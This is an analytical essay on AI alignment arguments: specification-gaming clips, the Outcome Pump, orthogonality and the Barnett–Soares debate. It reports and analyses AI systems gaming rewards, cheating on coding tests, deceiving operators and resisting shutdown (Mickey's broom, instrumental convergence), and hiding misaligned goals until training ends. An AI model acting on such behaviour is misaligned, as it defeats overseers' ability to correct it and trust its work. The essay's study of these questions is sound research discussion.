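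In MIRI's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) imagine a superintelligent system designed to cure cancer that steals resources, covers the biosphere with robotic laboratories and kidnaps test subjects. They argue that making such a system clever enough to work out the intended goal would not be enough, and they point to human beings as a real case of understanding a purpose without adopting it. People who learn that natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable only for the sake of reproduction do not suddenly find contraceptives abhorrent or feel a need to change their preferences to match.

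Natural selection intends nothing, hence the quotation marks. When MIRI announced *The Value Learning Problem*, a companion paper that repeats the comparison, commenters also objected that many people do consider contraception wrong, on the grounds that sex has a natural purpose. But those people generally believe the purpose is God's, and they already want to do what God wants. The exception therefore fits the premise, which allows that knowing a purpose can motivate someone who already cares about the wishes of whoever has that purpose.

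A more serious complaint is that evolution is poor evidence about AI. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, a character called Simplicia asks for empirical evidence about how training shapes artificial minds and is exasperated to get "the same analogy to an unrelated field" that she has heard for fifteen years. Her complaint is fair if the analogy is supposed to show what training usually does. A single person who reads Darwin and goes on using contraception is enough to prove that a mind can understand what it was selected for without wanting it, but even many such people would tell us little about how often training produces that result in machines. Present language models also differ from our ancestors in a way that matters. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness for natural selection to attach a motive to, whereas a language model has learned a great deal about what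 people want before its developers begin to shape its behaviour.

### Whether intelligence brings its own goals

The second premise rests on what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent a system is puts hardly any limit, in principle, on which final goals it could have. Yudkowsky once sent the economist Bryan Caplan a numbered version of the risk argument and asked which parts he denied. Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but found the rest of the statement on orthogonality too full of jargon to judge.

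In his statement, Yudkowsky also rejected moral internalism, the view that recognising something as right brings some motive to do it. The risk argument does not depend on whether internalism is true. Even if recognising a moral truth always gave a machine some motive to act on it, recognising its designers' wishes might not, since designers can want things that are wrong.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell rejects the separation of intelligence and goals for a different reason. In Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* (2022), she objects that most discussions imagine a machine that becomes superintelligent with no goals of its own until people insert some. She argues that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports this view of intelligence. Human intelligence is closely tied to goals and values, a sense of self, and a particular social and cultural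 environment. She thinks a generally intelligent system would much more likely have to develop its goals through an upbringing of its own.

Mitchell's evidence comes from one kind of mind, but the thesis is about what is possible in principle. Even among people, similar understanding can go with quite different aims. A good con artist needs to understand his victims' wishes about as well as a good nurse understands her patients'. Still, Mitchell may well be right that some combinations of understanding and aims would hardly ever arise in practice. A system that learns its abilities from human writing and human company might also pick up human concerns, which would make the bizarre, single-minded goals in the thought experiments less likely.

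Her view undermines the idea that a programmer inserts a goal, but it does not explain why a machine would want to do what we meant. If goals grow out of an upbringing, they will be the right ones only if the upbringing goes well, and designers will have less direct control over them. Even children, who have human brains, do not always grow up to do what their parents intended.

The psychologist Steven Pinker, like Mitchell, is unconvinced by the doom scenarios, but the two disagree about the premise that Loosemore, Bensinger and Bostrom argue over. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, quotes Pinker as saying that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". That is close to the orthogonality thesis, but Pinker uses it to argue that intelligent machines would have no reason to want to take over.

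### The Outcome Pump

A motive to serve human wishes would have to contain a good deal of detail, and that is the subject of a thought experiment from 2007. Yudkowsky, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, describes an Outcome Pump, a device with no mind and a tiny time machine inside. The user assigns a reset probability to each possible outcome. Whenever an outcome occurs, the device may send time back for another try, with that probability. The chance that an outcome finally stands is therefore proportional to

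p × (1 − r)

where p is its ordinary probability and r its reset probability. With a fair coin, a 99 percent reset for heads and a 1 percent reset for tails, the odds are 0.5 × 0.01 to 0.5 × 0.99, or 99 to 1 in favour of tails. Very unlikely events can win in this way. An explosion that is a thousand times less likely than a rescue will still be the likelier result if it is a million times more likely to escape a reset.

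In the story, the user's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The pump doesn't take instructions in English, so he holds up a photograph of her and sets it to favour outcomes in which she is further from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. He wanted her alive, unhurt and not terrified, and he would have preferred to save the dog too. The list of such conditions has no obvious end. Yudkowsky concludes that no safe wish is smaller than "an entire human morality".

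The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button, and it gives a reset probability of nearly one to any future in which somebody presses the button. The user reaches for it, but a burning beam crushes him before he can press it. This is another form of Yudkowsky's worry about checking code. A rule that discourages futures in which people object will favour futures in which they are content or can't reach the button. Loosemore's rule, which makes the machine ask beforehand, would at least have given the man a chance to say no.

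In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the essay because people were citing it as proof that he and MIRI had expected superintelligences to find human values hard to understand or predict. He called this a misrepresentation and pointed out that the essay's example contains no AI. He wrote that the essay is about the algorithmic complexity of human values, which is roughly the length of the shortest full description of them. This complexity is relevant to what someone would have to get a superintelligence to want, but not to what it could know.

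The original story supports him. The pump is intent-blind, like the boat, so its failure is not evidence about how well an intelligent machine would understand people. For the same reason, the story leaves open whether human values would be easier to give a machine as a goal if it already contained a good description of them. That question is behind Matthew Barnett's later rereading of these texts.

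### Goals learned from examples

Bostrom imagines a programmer who wants a machine to promote happiness and has to write it a utility function, a rule that scores possible worlds by how much happiness they contain. The programming language has no word for happiness, so the programmer must ultimately define it using mathematical operators and the addresses of memory registers. Developers of language models train a model on text and then shape its behaviour with examples and judgments, instead of writing such a definition.

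Soares and Fallenstein expected AI systems to learn their goals. They observed that hardly anyone could write a rule that picks out cats in photographs, but a system can learn to recognise cats from examples, and perhaps it could learn values the same way. But if the examples show happy people marked "good" and suffering people marked "bad", the simplest lesson may be that people value human-shaped things that look happy, and the system may start building cheerful animatronic dolls. They suggested building a system that notices what its examples leave open and asks about it.

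In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky calculates how many concepts fit a set of labelled examples. A black-and-white image 256 pixels square has 65,536 pixels, so there are N = 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible images. A concept such as "smile" sorts every image into yes or no, so there are 2^N possible concepts. Labelling n different images leaves 2^(N − n) concepts that fit all the labels. A learner can generalise from the labels only because it favours some concepts over others, and this preference, called its inductive bias, may not match what its teachers had in mind. He illustrates this with a possibly untrue story about an army neural network that seemed to have learned to spot camouflaged tanks but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, because all the photographs with tanks had been taken in cloudy weather.

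The count alone would also suggest that programs can't learn to recognise cats, but they do so very well. The risk depends on whether a system's biases still agree with ours in situations unlike its training examples, such as those that arise when it can do things nobody has done before. Hibbard revised his plan in 2004 to allow for a changing world. Machines would keep learning what human happiness is, and people's agreement would correct them. Christiano and colleagues later found, similarly, that feedback has to continue while the agent learns. Yudkowsky objected that a powerful machine might then mass-produce things that resemble programmers saying yes. But continued feedback does help as long as people can still give it freely and the machine still learns from it.

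Learning also changes the order of events that Bensinger relied on. His seed AI received its goals before it could understand human values. A language model learns from text what people mean by "happy" before anyone trains it to behave in a particular way, so training can use that concept and nobody has to build it out of memory addresses. This removes a real obstacle, but developers still have to get the system to aim at this concept and not at another that fits the same examples, such as whatever pleases the people who judge its answers. As long as the two agree on every training example, developers cannot tell from the examples which one the system has learned to pursue.

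Whether an AI with a learned goal misunderstands us or doesn't care what we meant can depend on when we examine it. Yudkowsky himself describes the real problem as "one of communication", of conveying the boundaries of a concept such as "good". Suppose that training on pictures of happy people gives a simple system the goal of making cheerful dolls. We would naturally say that it has misunderstood its trainers, and a few more examples might correct it. If it later becomes very capable and keeps the same goal, it will know exactly what they wanted and still make dolls, and explaining would no longer help.

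### From another goal to great harm

Soares and Fallenstein argue that a wrong goal could lead to great harm because almost all goals are easier to achieve with more resources, including those that people now use. A superintelligent system would therefore have reasons to take those resources, to deceive its operators, and to resist changes to its design. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. The system need not hate people or want power for its own sake, because it would take control as a means to its goal. Pinker's remark that the doom scenarios project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto machines therefore does not answer this argument, though it is a good answer to people who expect robots to crave domination.

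The argument depends partly on how much the system's goal demands. According to *Superintelligence 12*, Bostrom thinks that even a machine asked for exactly ten paperclips could find reasons to expand, since it could always become a little more certain that there were ten. The guide's own notes are less pessimistic, and suggest that long-term investment would be less worthwhile for goals that have a short time horizon or need few resources. Loosemore thinks that only a machine rigidly bound by his doctrine of infallibility could pursue efficiency so fanatically. That seems too strong, since a machine can be single-minded and still doubt its own reasoning, but many constraints that strongly influence its decisions could restrain it. The premise is most convincing for a system that plans far ahead towards an open-ended goal and has the power to carry out its plans. A system that has only learned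 a collection of habits in training may cause plenty of damage, but it has no further goal that would require the world's resources.

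## The argument that the clips illustrate the wrong failure

The machines in the risk argument know what their designers meant. The boat, the arm and the hand had no idea that anyone meant anything. Critics think this difference spoils the clips as illustrations, and their case has three premises:

1. The agents in the clips had no grasp of anyone's intent.
2. The central argument about AI risk concerns systems that do grasp it.
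3. An illustration that differs from its subject on the very point at issue misleads.

The clips therefore mislead viewers, seemingly by reassuring them. Someone who has just watched a boat burn in a lagoon because the program steering it has no concept of a race may well conclude that a smarter program would avoid the mistake. Proponents of the risk argument spend much of their time trying to rebut that conclusion.

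If the criticism succeeds, it counts against the clips but leaves the argument for AI risk largely unchanged. Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) draws on interviews with six researchers who work on the danger that AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Several said that observed cases made up only a small part of their reasons for concern. One attributed 60 percent to conceptual arguments and 40 percent to examples, but admitted that the numbers were more or less made up. Hadshar interviewed no sceptics, but the relevant reasons here are those of people who already accept the argument, and clips such as the boat video do not seem to be high among them.

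### A fault in the score

The clearest support for the first premise comes from METR, which wrote in June 2025 that the boat's agent could not have known it was cheating, and contrasted it with recent language models that cheat. The same is true of the agents controlling the arm and the hand. OpenAI had already more or less conceded the point in its *Faulty reward functions* post, where it hoped to get a "common sense" reward function from other games, which implies that the boat's agent lacked common sense.

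But the failure may not come from a lack of understanding. Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification rather than the learning algorithm. In their DeepMind post, they write that a fuller specification of the stacking task would also require the red brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue brick. Adding these conditions would change the formula without teaching the arm what a stack is.

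The systems in these experiments did not misunderstand their designers. Misunderstanding means receiving a message and getting it wrong, and the designers sent the boat no message. They trained it to increase a score. Critics who describe the clips as failures of understanding are right that understanding was absent, but they make it sound as though the machine tried to work out what people wanted and failed.

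This corrects the critics' wording but leaves their premise intact, since the premise is only that the agents had no grasp of intent. Its main effect is to change what the clips illustrate. They show designers who rewarded something other than what they wanted and did not realise it until they saw the result. Designers can make that mistake with any system, including one that understands people very well.

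One passage in the DeepMind post complicates the division of blame. The simulated robot that slid along the ground with its legs hooked together was exploiting a bug, and Krakovna and colleagues think the deeper problem was a false assumption about the simulator's physics. They compare it to a traffic-routing system whose designers assume that its software has no security holes. Such assumptions are usually "details that simply never occurred to the designer", so even careful designers cannot list them all. Krakovna and colleagues therefore ask whether researchers could design agents that correct false assumptions instead of gaming them. An agent with that ability would deserve some of the blame for exploiting a gap, as would a builder who used a mistake in the plans to save on bricks. The boat had no such ability, so in its case the blame belongs to the score.

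### Risk arguments about the specification itself

The second premise is true of the argument that Bostrom, Bensinger and Yudkowsky defend. But other writers base their arguments on bad specifications alone, without mentioning what the machine knows.

Hadshar's review, for example, divides the ways in which AI systems could come to have harmful goals into two. One is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it later, like the agent that ran to where the coin used to be. The other is specification gaming, in which capable systems "learn designer-specified goals which diverge from intended goals in unforeseen ways". Her first example of specification gaming is CoastRunners, and the boat is a literal instance of training following a score that differs from what its designers wanted.

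Systems with no concept of intent can also hurt people. Hadshar describes a healthcare screening system that developers trained to predict the cost of patients' care. Hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients because of unequal access to care, so the system rated them as less sick than white patients even when they had more chronic illnesses. The system had no concept of what screening is for, just as the boat had no concept of racing. The critics' distinction hardly matters to anyone worried about harms like this.

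*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that if it is tricky to say exactly what we want from a boat-racing program, it will be much harder to capture the nuances of human values in every possible situation. In an essay published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, the computer scientist Stuart Russell similarly expects the usual way of building AI to become untenable because of "the difficulty of specifying objectives completely and correctly". In *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks* (2023), Leonard Dung uses examples from game-playing agents and language models to argue that more capable systems pose greater danger.

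The boat is good evidence for what these arguments say about people, because able researchers at OpenAI picked a score that did not measure racing, even though racing is a simple activity. It is a weaker illustration of a catastrophe. Hadshar notes that a misspecified goal could cause large-scale harm only if it were subtle enough for people to use the system in a high-stakes setting, and yet led to behaviour extremely far from what they intended. She found no catastrophic example. The boat meets neither condition, since anybody can see within seconds that something has gone wrong, and a lost race in a computer game harms no one. The hovering hand comes a little closer, because its judges approved of what it did.

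An argument about bad specifications also probably can't leave out understanding once systems become very capable. Suppose designers write a faulty goal for a system that understands them perfectly. If the system gives enough weight to their intent, it will notice the fault and ask about it, and the fault will do no harm. The specification is dangerous only if the system follows it anyway. Russell's own remedy depends on this. He wants machines to be uncertain about the true objective and therefore defer to people, so that the written objective is no longer final.

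When applied to superintelligence, the argument from bad specifications thus becomes the argument about knowing and not caring. The clips can illustrate one premise of that argument, that programming or training may give a system a goal we didn't intend. Even then, they show that a system can score well without doing what its designers intended more clearly than they show an agent with a goal. They don't show whether a system that understood the intention would act on it.

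### What an illustration has to share with its subject

Nearly every illustration differs from its subject in most respects. A crash-test dummy can't feel anything, but it still illustrates quite well what a steering column does to a rib cage, and it would mislead only someone who wanted to know how much a crash hurts. So the third premise depends on the words "the very point at issue", and that point depends on what the person showing the clip is claiming.

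Defenders of the clips can say that the boat and a superintelligence are alike in one important way, because in both cases stronger optimisation of the score leads further from the intent. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that correct specification can become more important as learning algorithms improve, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* says more bluntly that a more intelligent AI is better at gaming its goals. Hadshar cites experimental support from Pan and colleagues (2022), who gave misspecified goals to reinforcement learning agents of different ability. The more capable agents departed further from what was intended, sometimes very suddenly, which would make the departure hard to anticipate.

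The boat clip alone does not show this feature, because it shows an agent at only one level of skill, and a trend needs at least two levels. A viewer would have to see a less skilled agent that never discovers the lagoon and finishes the race, followed by a more skilled one that finds the three targets.

A harder problem for the defenders is that a superintelligence would both search better than the boat and understand the intent. In the sum S + w × I, better search finds options with a higher S, while better understanding makes I accurate. These changes can have opposite effects. Suppose again that finishing the race scores 100, and compare a system that gives intent no weight with one that gives it a weight of 50 as soon as it has any idea what the intent is.

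| Ability | Best exploit found | Weight 0 | Weight 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor search, no idea of intent | none | finishes | finishes |
| Good search, no idea of intent | 120 | loops | loops |
| Good search, correct idea of intent | 120 | loops | finishes (150 to 120) |
| Excellent search, correct idea of intent | 200 | loops | loops (200 to 150) |

With no weight on intent, the system loops as soon as it can find the lagoon and never stops, however well it understands what we meant. With a weight of 50, understanding brings the boat back to the race until it finds an exploit whose reward outweighs the weight on intent. With a much larger weight, it might never loop again. The boat in the clip belongs in the second row, where the two columns are the same. The best reason to take the critics seriously is that the footage would look identical whether a boat that understood more would race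 or loop.

Understanding can also make exploits more effective, which the table leaves out. Krakovna and colleagues imagine the traffic system raising its users' satisfaction by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach. A system that understood people better could nudge them more effectively. Similarly, a robot hand that knew what its judges were looking for, but gave no weight to why, could fake a grasp far more convincingly than one that had stumbled on a good angle. So when a system gives little weight to intent, understanding widens the gap between its score and what people wanted.

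Results so far conflict on which of these effects is larger in practice. Rogero places the clips at the start of a progression that runs from simple exploits through deliberate cheating to coordinated cyberattacks, so the exploits have become more sophisticated. It is less clear whether more capable language models cheat more often. According to his survey, the coding company Cursor found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench found the same, except for Anthropic's Claude models, while SpecBench found that more capable models cheated less. The tests differ in many ways, which may account for some of the disagreement. Together, the results don't support a simple rule that more capability means more gaming, as the boat might suggest.

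The clips differ from the risk argument in a second way, which critics mention less often. The arm's designers saw it flip the brick, changed the reward and retrained it, and the arm did not resist. Daniel Eth, in an introduction to the subject for the course provider BlueDot, describes a catch-22 that would arise with more advanced systems. Nobody can train a system to bring all its goals into line with its overseer's until it understands how they differ, but once it understands, it has a reason to hide the difference until training is over. The arm never reached that second stage, so its clip makes this kind of failure look easy to notice and repair. Eth calls the catch-22 speculative, and its first half may not apply to language models. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* points out that these models have to learn very early what "helpfulness" and "honesty" mean.

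### The misreading in print

People have written that AI is dangerous because it cannot tell what we want, as we would expect if the clips invite that thought.

Melanie Mitchell begins her 2022 column in Quanta Magazine with DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean", an old computer command that tried to guess what a programmer had intended by a faulty instruction. She writes that computers "frequently misconstrue what we want them to do", and gives two examples. An image classifier got suspiciously good results by timing how long each file took to open, which worked because its makers had stored the different kinds of image in different databases. In the other example, the owner of a Roomba connected it to a neural network that rewarded speed and punished collisions of the front bumper, and the Roomba learned to drive backwards.

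These stories are of the same type as the boat, and "misconstrue" fits them no better. Nobody had told the Roomba that the point was to spare the furniture. Mitchell then writes that alignment researchers see a darker side to such anecdotes and regard "the machines' inability to discern what we really want them to do" as an existential risk. Bostrom wrote almost the reverse about his own examples, in which the machine may understand perfectly well what we want. Mitchell's summary also conflicts with a sentence she quotes from Russell, which attributes the inability to humans. In his recipe for catastrophe, the machine is "highly competent" and the humans have "an imperfect ability to specify human preferences".

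As an outsider, she had some excuse for concluding that alignment researchers fear machines that can't infer what we want. She reports that many of them put their hopes in inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches people and infers what they want. OpenAI had also talked about goals being "misinterpreted" when it released the boat clip.

An earlier newspaper article contains both the reassurance and the misreading. Mitchell (2019), in *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, discusses Russell's scenario of a climate control system that decides to restore the atmosphere by reducing the human population to zero. She objects that such a machine would be far smarter than any human and yet lack common sense. She thinks a generally intelligent machine would pursue its objectives within limits set by the "common sense, values and social judgment without which general intelligence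 cannot exist", though she admits that she can't prove this. Her list includes values as well as knowledge, so she is not simply confusing the two, and if she is right about values, the risk argument fails. But a machine needs only common sense, not values, to see that nobody wanted a planet without people, and Russell's machine could see this and still carry out its plan.

Janelle Shane's *The weird world of AI*, an extract from her popular book on machine learning, uses similar anecdotes to warn of the opposite danger to the one Bostrom describes. Her principles include that AI "does not really understand the problem you want it to solve" and that the danger is "not that it's too smart but that it's not smart enough". In her talk *The danger of AI is weirder than you think*, a program that has to get a robot from one point to another builds the robot's parts into a tower, which falls over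 and lands at the destination. Her principles are a fair account of that program, but as a forecast they imply that the danger should shrink as machines get smarter, which the risk argument denies.

People who believe the risk argument can slip into similar language. Eth's introduction uses the boat as an example of systems that achieve their exact goals "in surprising ways that violate a commonsense, humanlike understanding". It then says that advanced systems "may similarly" satisfy a specification while violating what we want, and a reader could easily take the similarity to include the lack of understanding. Eth later rules this out. He defines advanced AI as able to do nearly all the mental work that people do. Much of that work requires a grasp of vague human aims, so the AI would probably understand where its goals conflicted with its designers' intentions, but it wouldn't necessarily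 act on that understanding. Eth states the argument correctly, but he does so well after the boat example, and people who have seen only the clip don't see the correction.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, shows that the reassurance can be a serious objection. He cites the Lego arm as a real case of misspecified reward, along with an agent that was supposed to minimise the number of dry tomatoes in its view and put a bucket over its head. He says such failures are easy to understand when people have to hard-code a goal as a simple instruction, but we cannot just assume that a superintelligent system would have "such a primitive understanding of morality or human instructions" that it would need its goals in that form. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with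 the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible. When he asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research, it said no and gave the right reasons.

Thorstad's answer is a fair reply to anyone who argues directly from the arm to superintelligence. It also concerns more than understanding, since he thinks GPT-4o responded to aims such as saving lives and did not merely recognise them. But he asked it for a statement about an imaginary situation, and a system that knew the right answer but gave it no weight could have produced the same statement. One condition he considers in his own account of what the risk argument needs is "catastrophic underweighting", in which an agent attaches much less importance to human disempowerment than it should. An agent could understand morality well and still do this, so the objection needs evidence about what such systems do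 as well as what they can explain.

Four writers don't represent everyone who watches these clips, and most of the four had also read a good deal. If anything, this makes the pattern more worrying, because ordinary viewers usually have less background knowledge to correct the impression.

### The version that goes through

The argument in its original form proves too much. It would condemn the boat even as an example of a badly chosen score, and as that the boat is excellent. A narrower version is much harder to resist:

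1. The agents in the clips had no idea of anyone's intent.
2. The claim that someone wants to illustrate is that a system can know the intent and give it too little weight.
3. Footage of an agent with no idea of intent looks the same whatever weight a more knowing version of it would give to intent.

A clip therefore gives viewers no reason to believe that particular claim, and it misleads them if they treat it as evidence. This is so even if the footage is genuine and the narration describes the boat accurately. A sentence such as "now imagine that this boat were much smarter than us" causes the problem because it changes the boat's intelligence, and the boat's limited intelligence was the only thing that explained why it could not have known better.

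For the same reason, the reply that a smarter machine would know better is a sensible response to the clip alone. The viewer has seen one failure, in a system that understood nothing, and supposes that understanding would fix it. It would, if the system also gave enough weight to what people intended. The reply is weak because "know better" ordinarily covers both knowing what one ought to do and doing it. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) separates the two when it answers this reply. The distinction has to be explained in words, because the boat in the clip knew nothing and so can't show a system that knows what it ought to do and doesn't do it.

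## Whether chatbots' common sense makes the clips obsolete

A chatbot can explain that the boat in CoastRunners was supposed to finish the race. The program steering the boat in the 2016 video had no concept of a race, so people who use chatbots every day may wonder what they can still learn from it. The answer depends on what they mean by common sense in a chatbot.

Suppose a woman plans to leave her job and open a restaurant. She asks a chatbot for an honest opinion of her business plan, which is bad. "The chatbot has common sense" could then mean any of four things:

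1. It can state her intent. If someone asks, it will explain that she wants to hear about the flaws before she resigns.
2. It can judge outcomes about as well as a person, in a form that people can read. Given an honest reply and a flattering one, it will say which would serve her better.
3. It usually acts on people's intent. Most of the time, it will tell her about the flaws.
4. It gives her intent weight of its own, which would hold under pressure. It would tell her about the flaws even if flattery earned a higher score.

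In the sum S + w × I, a chatbot's ability to state intent and judge outcomes shows that I is accurate, but not how large w is. We can't tell that from good behaviour either when the good behaviour also scores best. Suppose human raters give an honest reply 100 points and a rude one 60. A system that gives intent no weight will choose the honest reply, and so will a system that gives it a weight of 50. If the raters give flattery 120 points, the first system will flatter the user, but the second will stay honest, because its total for honesty is 100 + 50 = 150.

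The clips are still good examples of a badly chosen score even if all four claims are true. The larger warning, that a powerful system could know what we want and do something else, depends on the claim about weight. If chatbots already give people's intent plenty of weight, and keep doing so as they become more capable, a bad score will do much less harm and the boat clip will mainly be of historical interest. Chatbots usually do what people mean, which is some evidence that this is happening, but researchers disagree sharply about how strong that evidence is.

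### Barnett's argument about value specification

In October 2023, seven months after OpenAI released GPT-4, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that the model should make MIRI's researchers more hopeful. He agreed that MIRI had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values and thought it would be hard to make one care about them. He therefore rejected a cruder argument that other people were already making, that Yudkowsky had expected machines not to understand human values and GPT-4 had proved him wrong.

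Barnett's own argument concerned value specification, the problem of supplying a usable measure of what people value. A solution would be a function that rates how good any described outcome is, accurately enough that a machine could safely maximise the rating. He distinguished this from understanding because people must be able to access the measure and use it. A machine that understood our values perfectly might lie about them or stay silent, and its understanding would then give people no measure they could use.

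Barnett thought GPT-4 was well on the way to supplying a specification of human values. It usually gave a reasonable verdict on outcomes people described to it, and it tended to do what he meant even when he had literally said something else. He did not claim that it cared about human values. He argued that MIRI had expected both specifying values and getting a machine to pursue them to be hard, and that the first was turning out to be easier than MIRI had said.

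Barnett asked only for judgment about as good as an ordinary person's, a standard he took from Yudkowsky's own story about the Outcome Pump. In the story, a man wants his mother to come out of a fire alive and unhurt. Any son could judge that outcome to be the right one, so Barnett thought it unreasonable to demand superhuman ethics from GPT-4.

MIRI's papers do describe specification as a difficulty. An early abstract of *The Value Learning Problem*, by Nate Soares, warns that "the fit between human intentions and formal specification could be poor", which supports Barnett's account of what MIRI was worried about. But when Soares replied to Barnett, he pointed to a different version that supports his own account. It says that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them.

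### Mickey Mouse's broom

Barnett also relied on *Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause* (Soares, 2017), the text of a talk Soares gave at Google as MIRI's executive director. The talk draws on Disney's *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water, and it keeps fetching water until the room floods. Soares imagined that Mickey had written a program for the broom. The program predicts the score each available action would earn and picks one with a high expected score.

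Suppose the score is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 otherwise. The expected score is then the probability that the cauldron is full. If the broom is 99.9 percent sure that it is, fetching another pail in case of a leak might raise that to 99.95 percent. This adds only 0.0005 to the expected score, but the broom fetches the pail because the score includes no penalty for a wet floor. A penalty of 0.01 would stop it, but Mickey would also have to remember to penalize harm to the furniture, the neighbours and everything else he cares about.

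Soares called the flood "pretty realistic" by the standards of fiction about AI, and he thought the same of the next scene, in which Mickey tries to stop the broom and fails. A program that models its surroundings well enough will predict that a shutdown would lower its score, which gives it a reason to avoid one. Unlike the intent-blind boat, this broom is indifferent. If it can predict that Mickey will try to shut it down, it can presumably also predict that he will hate the flood, but its program gives his wishes no value.

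Barnett read the talk as evidence that MIRI thought specification was hard, and much of the talk supports him. The first fault Soares found with Mickey's program was that it left out things Mickey cared about. He also said the serious question was how to ensure that "the objectives we've specified are correct". But later in the talk he separated two tasks, learning what people value and getting a system's search for actions to aim at what it had learned. He thought the "most neglected, tractable, and important safety problems" were in the second task. He even thought it plausible that a system could learn the concept of value from data.

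Soares also used the broom from *Fantasia* as an example for the general public. In Nautilus' *Scary AI Is More Fantasia Than Terminator*, he called the film a "much better fictional illustration" of AI going wrong than the Terminator films. Readers of the article could easily have come to expect machines that take instructions too literally.

Barnett predicted that near-future AI systems would not fail dramatically at tasks like filling a cauldron. MIRI's defenders replied that the example showed how hard it is to turn even a small task into a complete ranking of outcomes that a machine could safely optimize. They said it had never been about whether a machine would understand the word "fill". Chatbots don't disprove that difficulty, because nobody gives them such a ranking. But they do weaken the example as a forecast, because developers found a way to get small tasks done without writing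 one.

### What Yudkowsky and Soares replied

Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought, at any time since 1996, that a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people would approve of. In 2024 he guessed that somebody might have to put tens of thousands of bits of information into a machine's preferences, each bit being the answer to one yes-or-no question. He added that his essay about the pump had left open whether supplying these answers was difficult, and did not rule out people simply typing them in.

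Yudkowsky compared progress in predicting human judgments to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Such a machine would include the bearings, but a lack of them isn't why nobody can build one. Barnett replied that he hadn't made the claim Yudkowsky was rebutting, since he had said from the start that MIRI expected machines to understand people.

Soares engaged more with the claim about specification. He thought the hard part was finding concepts that would still lead to good results when a very powerful system pursued them as far as it could. He didn't think ordinary people could do this directly, so a machine that matched their judgment would not have solved the problem. GPT-4 might know what to do when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre, but he had never considered such questions the hard part.

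A good judge might still be a poor target for a system to optimize. Suppose a judge rates nearly every plan correctly but mistakes one bad plan in 10,000 for an excellent one, and only one plan in a million is excellent. A system that searches through plans and takes the first one the judge rates excellent will end up with a bad plan about 99 times in 100. The same judge would seem very reliable in ordinary conversation, where nobody searches through a million plans. The hovering hand resulted from a weakness of this kind, because training searched through many movements and settled on one that its judges wrongly liked.

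Soares conceded that sufficiently careful people might manage it indirectly, by pointing a system at whatever they would conclude after long reflection, and that value learning might not be very hard if such methods worked. Barnett thought that if people were allowed time and discussion, language models should be allowed the same. Soares objected that a model's picture of how people reflect would contain small errors, which could grow into large differences in what the system ended up pursuing.

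### Whether a good description makes a good motive

Other participants tried to find where the two sides disagreed. One suggested that GPT-4 had made the message to a future machine very short. Instead of thousands of details about what people value, the message could be "ask GPT what is good". Barnett accepted this as a reasonable summary of his view. A critic answered that "dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers" is just as short, and nobody thinks it solves the problem. Barnett's defenders pointed out that a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, whereas a language model could be part of the system that makes it.

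Another participant made a subtler objection. A learner that knows a lot about the world can describe our values briefly, but it can describe other goals briefly too. Suppose that training favours simple goals, so that the chance of getting a particular goal is proportional to

2^(−L)

where L is the number of bits the learner needs to describe that goal, given what it already knows. Suppose also that, for a learner that knows nothing, "do what people intend" takes 10,000 bits and "win people's approval" takes 9,990. After reading most of the internet, it might need only 30 bits for the first and 20 for the second. Both goals have become vastly easier to describe, but the gap is still ten bits, so approval remains 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times more likely.

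These numbers are invented, and the gap could just as well favour the goal we want. Training examples in which approval and intent differ can also rule out the wrong goal, so a preference for simplicity is not the only influence. But the objection shows that Barnett's evidence cannot settle the claim about weight.

Part of the quarrel was only about how prominent specification had been among MIRI's past worries, and the texts give each side some support. Barnett suspected that MIRI had expected machines to master language only shortly before they became dangerous, which would be too late to help. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues conceded that the two of them had not foreseen such good language ability so early.

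The disagreements that matter now are whether roughly human judgment is good enough for a powerful system to aim at, and whether having that judgment in readable form makes it much easier to give a system the right motives. Barnett argues persuasively that specifying what we want now looks far easier for the tasks people actually give chatbots. Soares is right that this is weak evidence about a machine that searches much harder than people do. Neither thinks a correct answer to an ethical question proves that the machine cares.

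### Whether helpfulness is evidence of caring

By 2025 the argument had moved from the answers models can produce to how they behave. Soares and Yudkowsky had published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that current methods produce systems with strange drives that overlap with what their makers want but don't match it. In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), the host asked Soares why chatbots' everyday helpfulness shouldn't give people hope.

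Soares said that two theories predict chatbots' helpfulness equally well. One is that developers are learning how to make AI systems care about the right things. The other is that the systems have odd drives that happen to produce helpful behaviour in training. He therefore called their helpfulness "not evidence either way". Similarly, early humans had many children, but no one could have inferred from this that their descendants would invent birth control. He looks instead to cases where the theories make different predictions.

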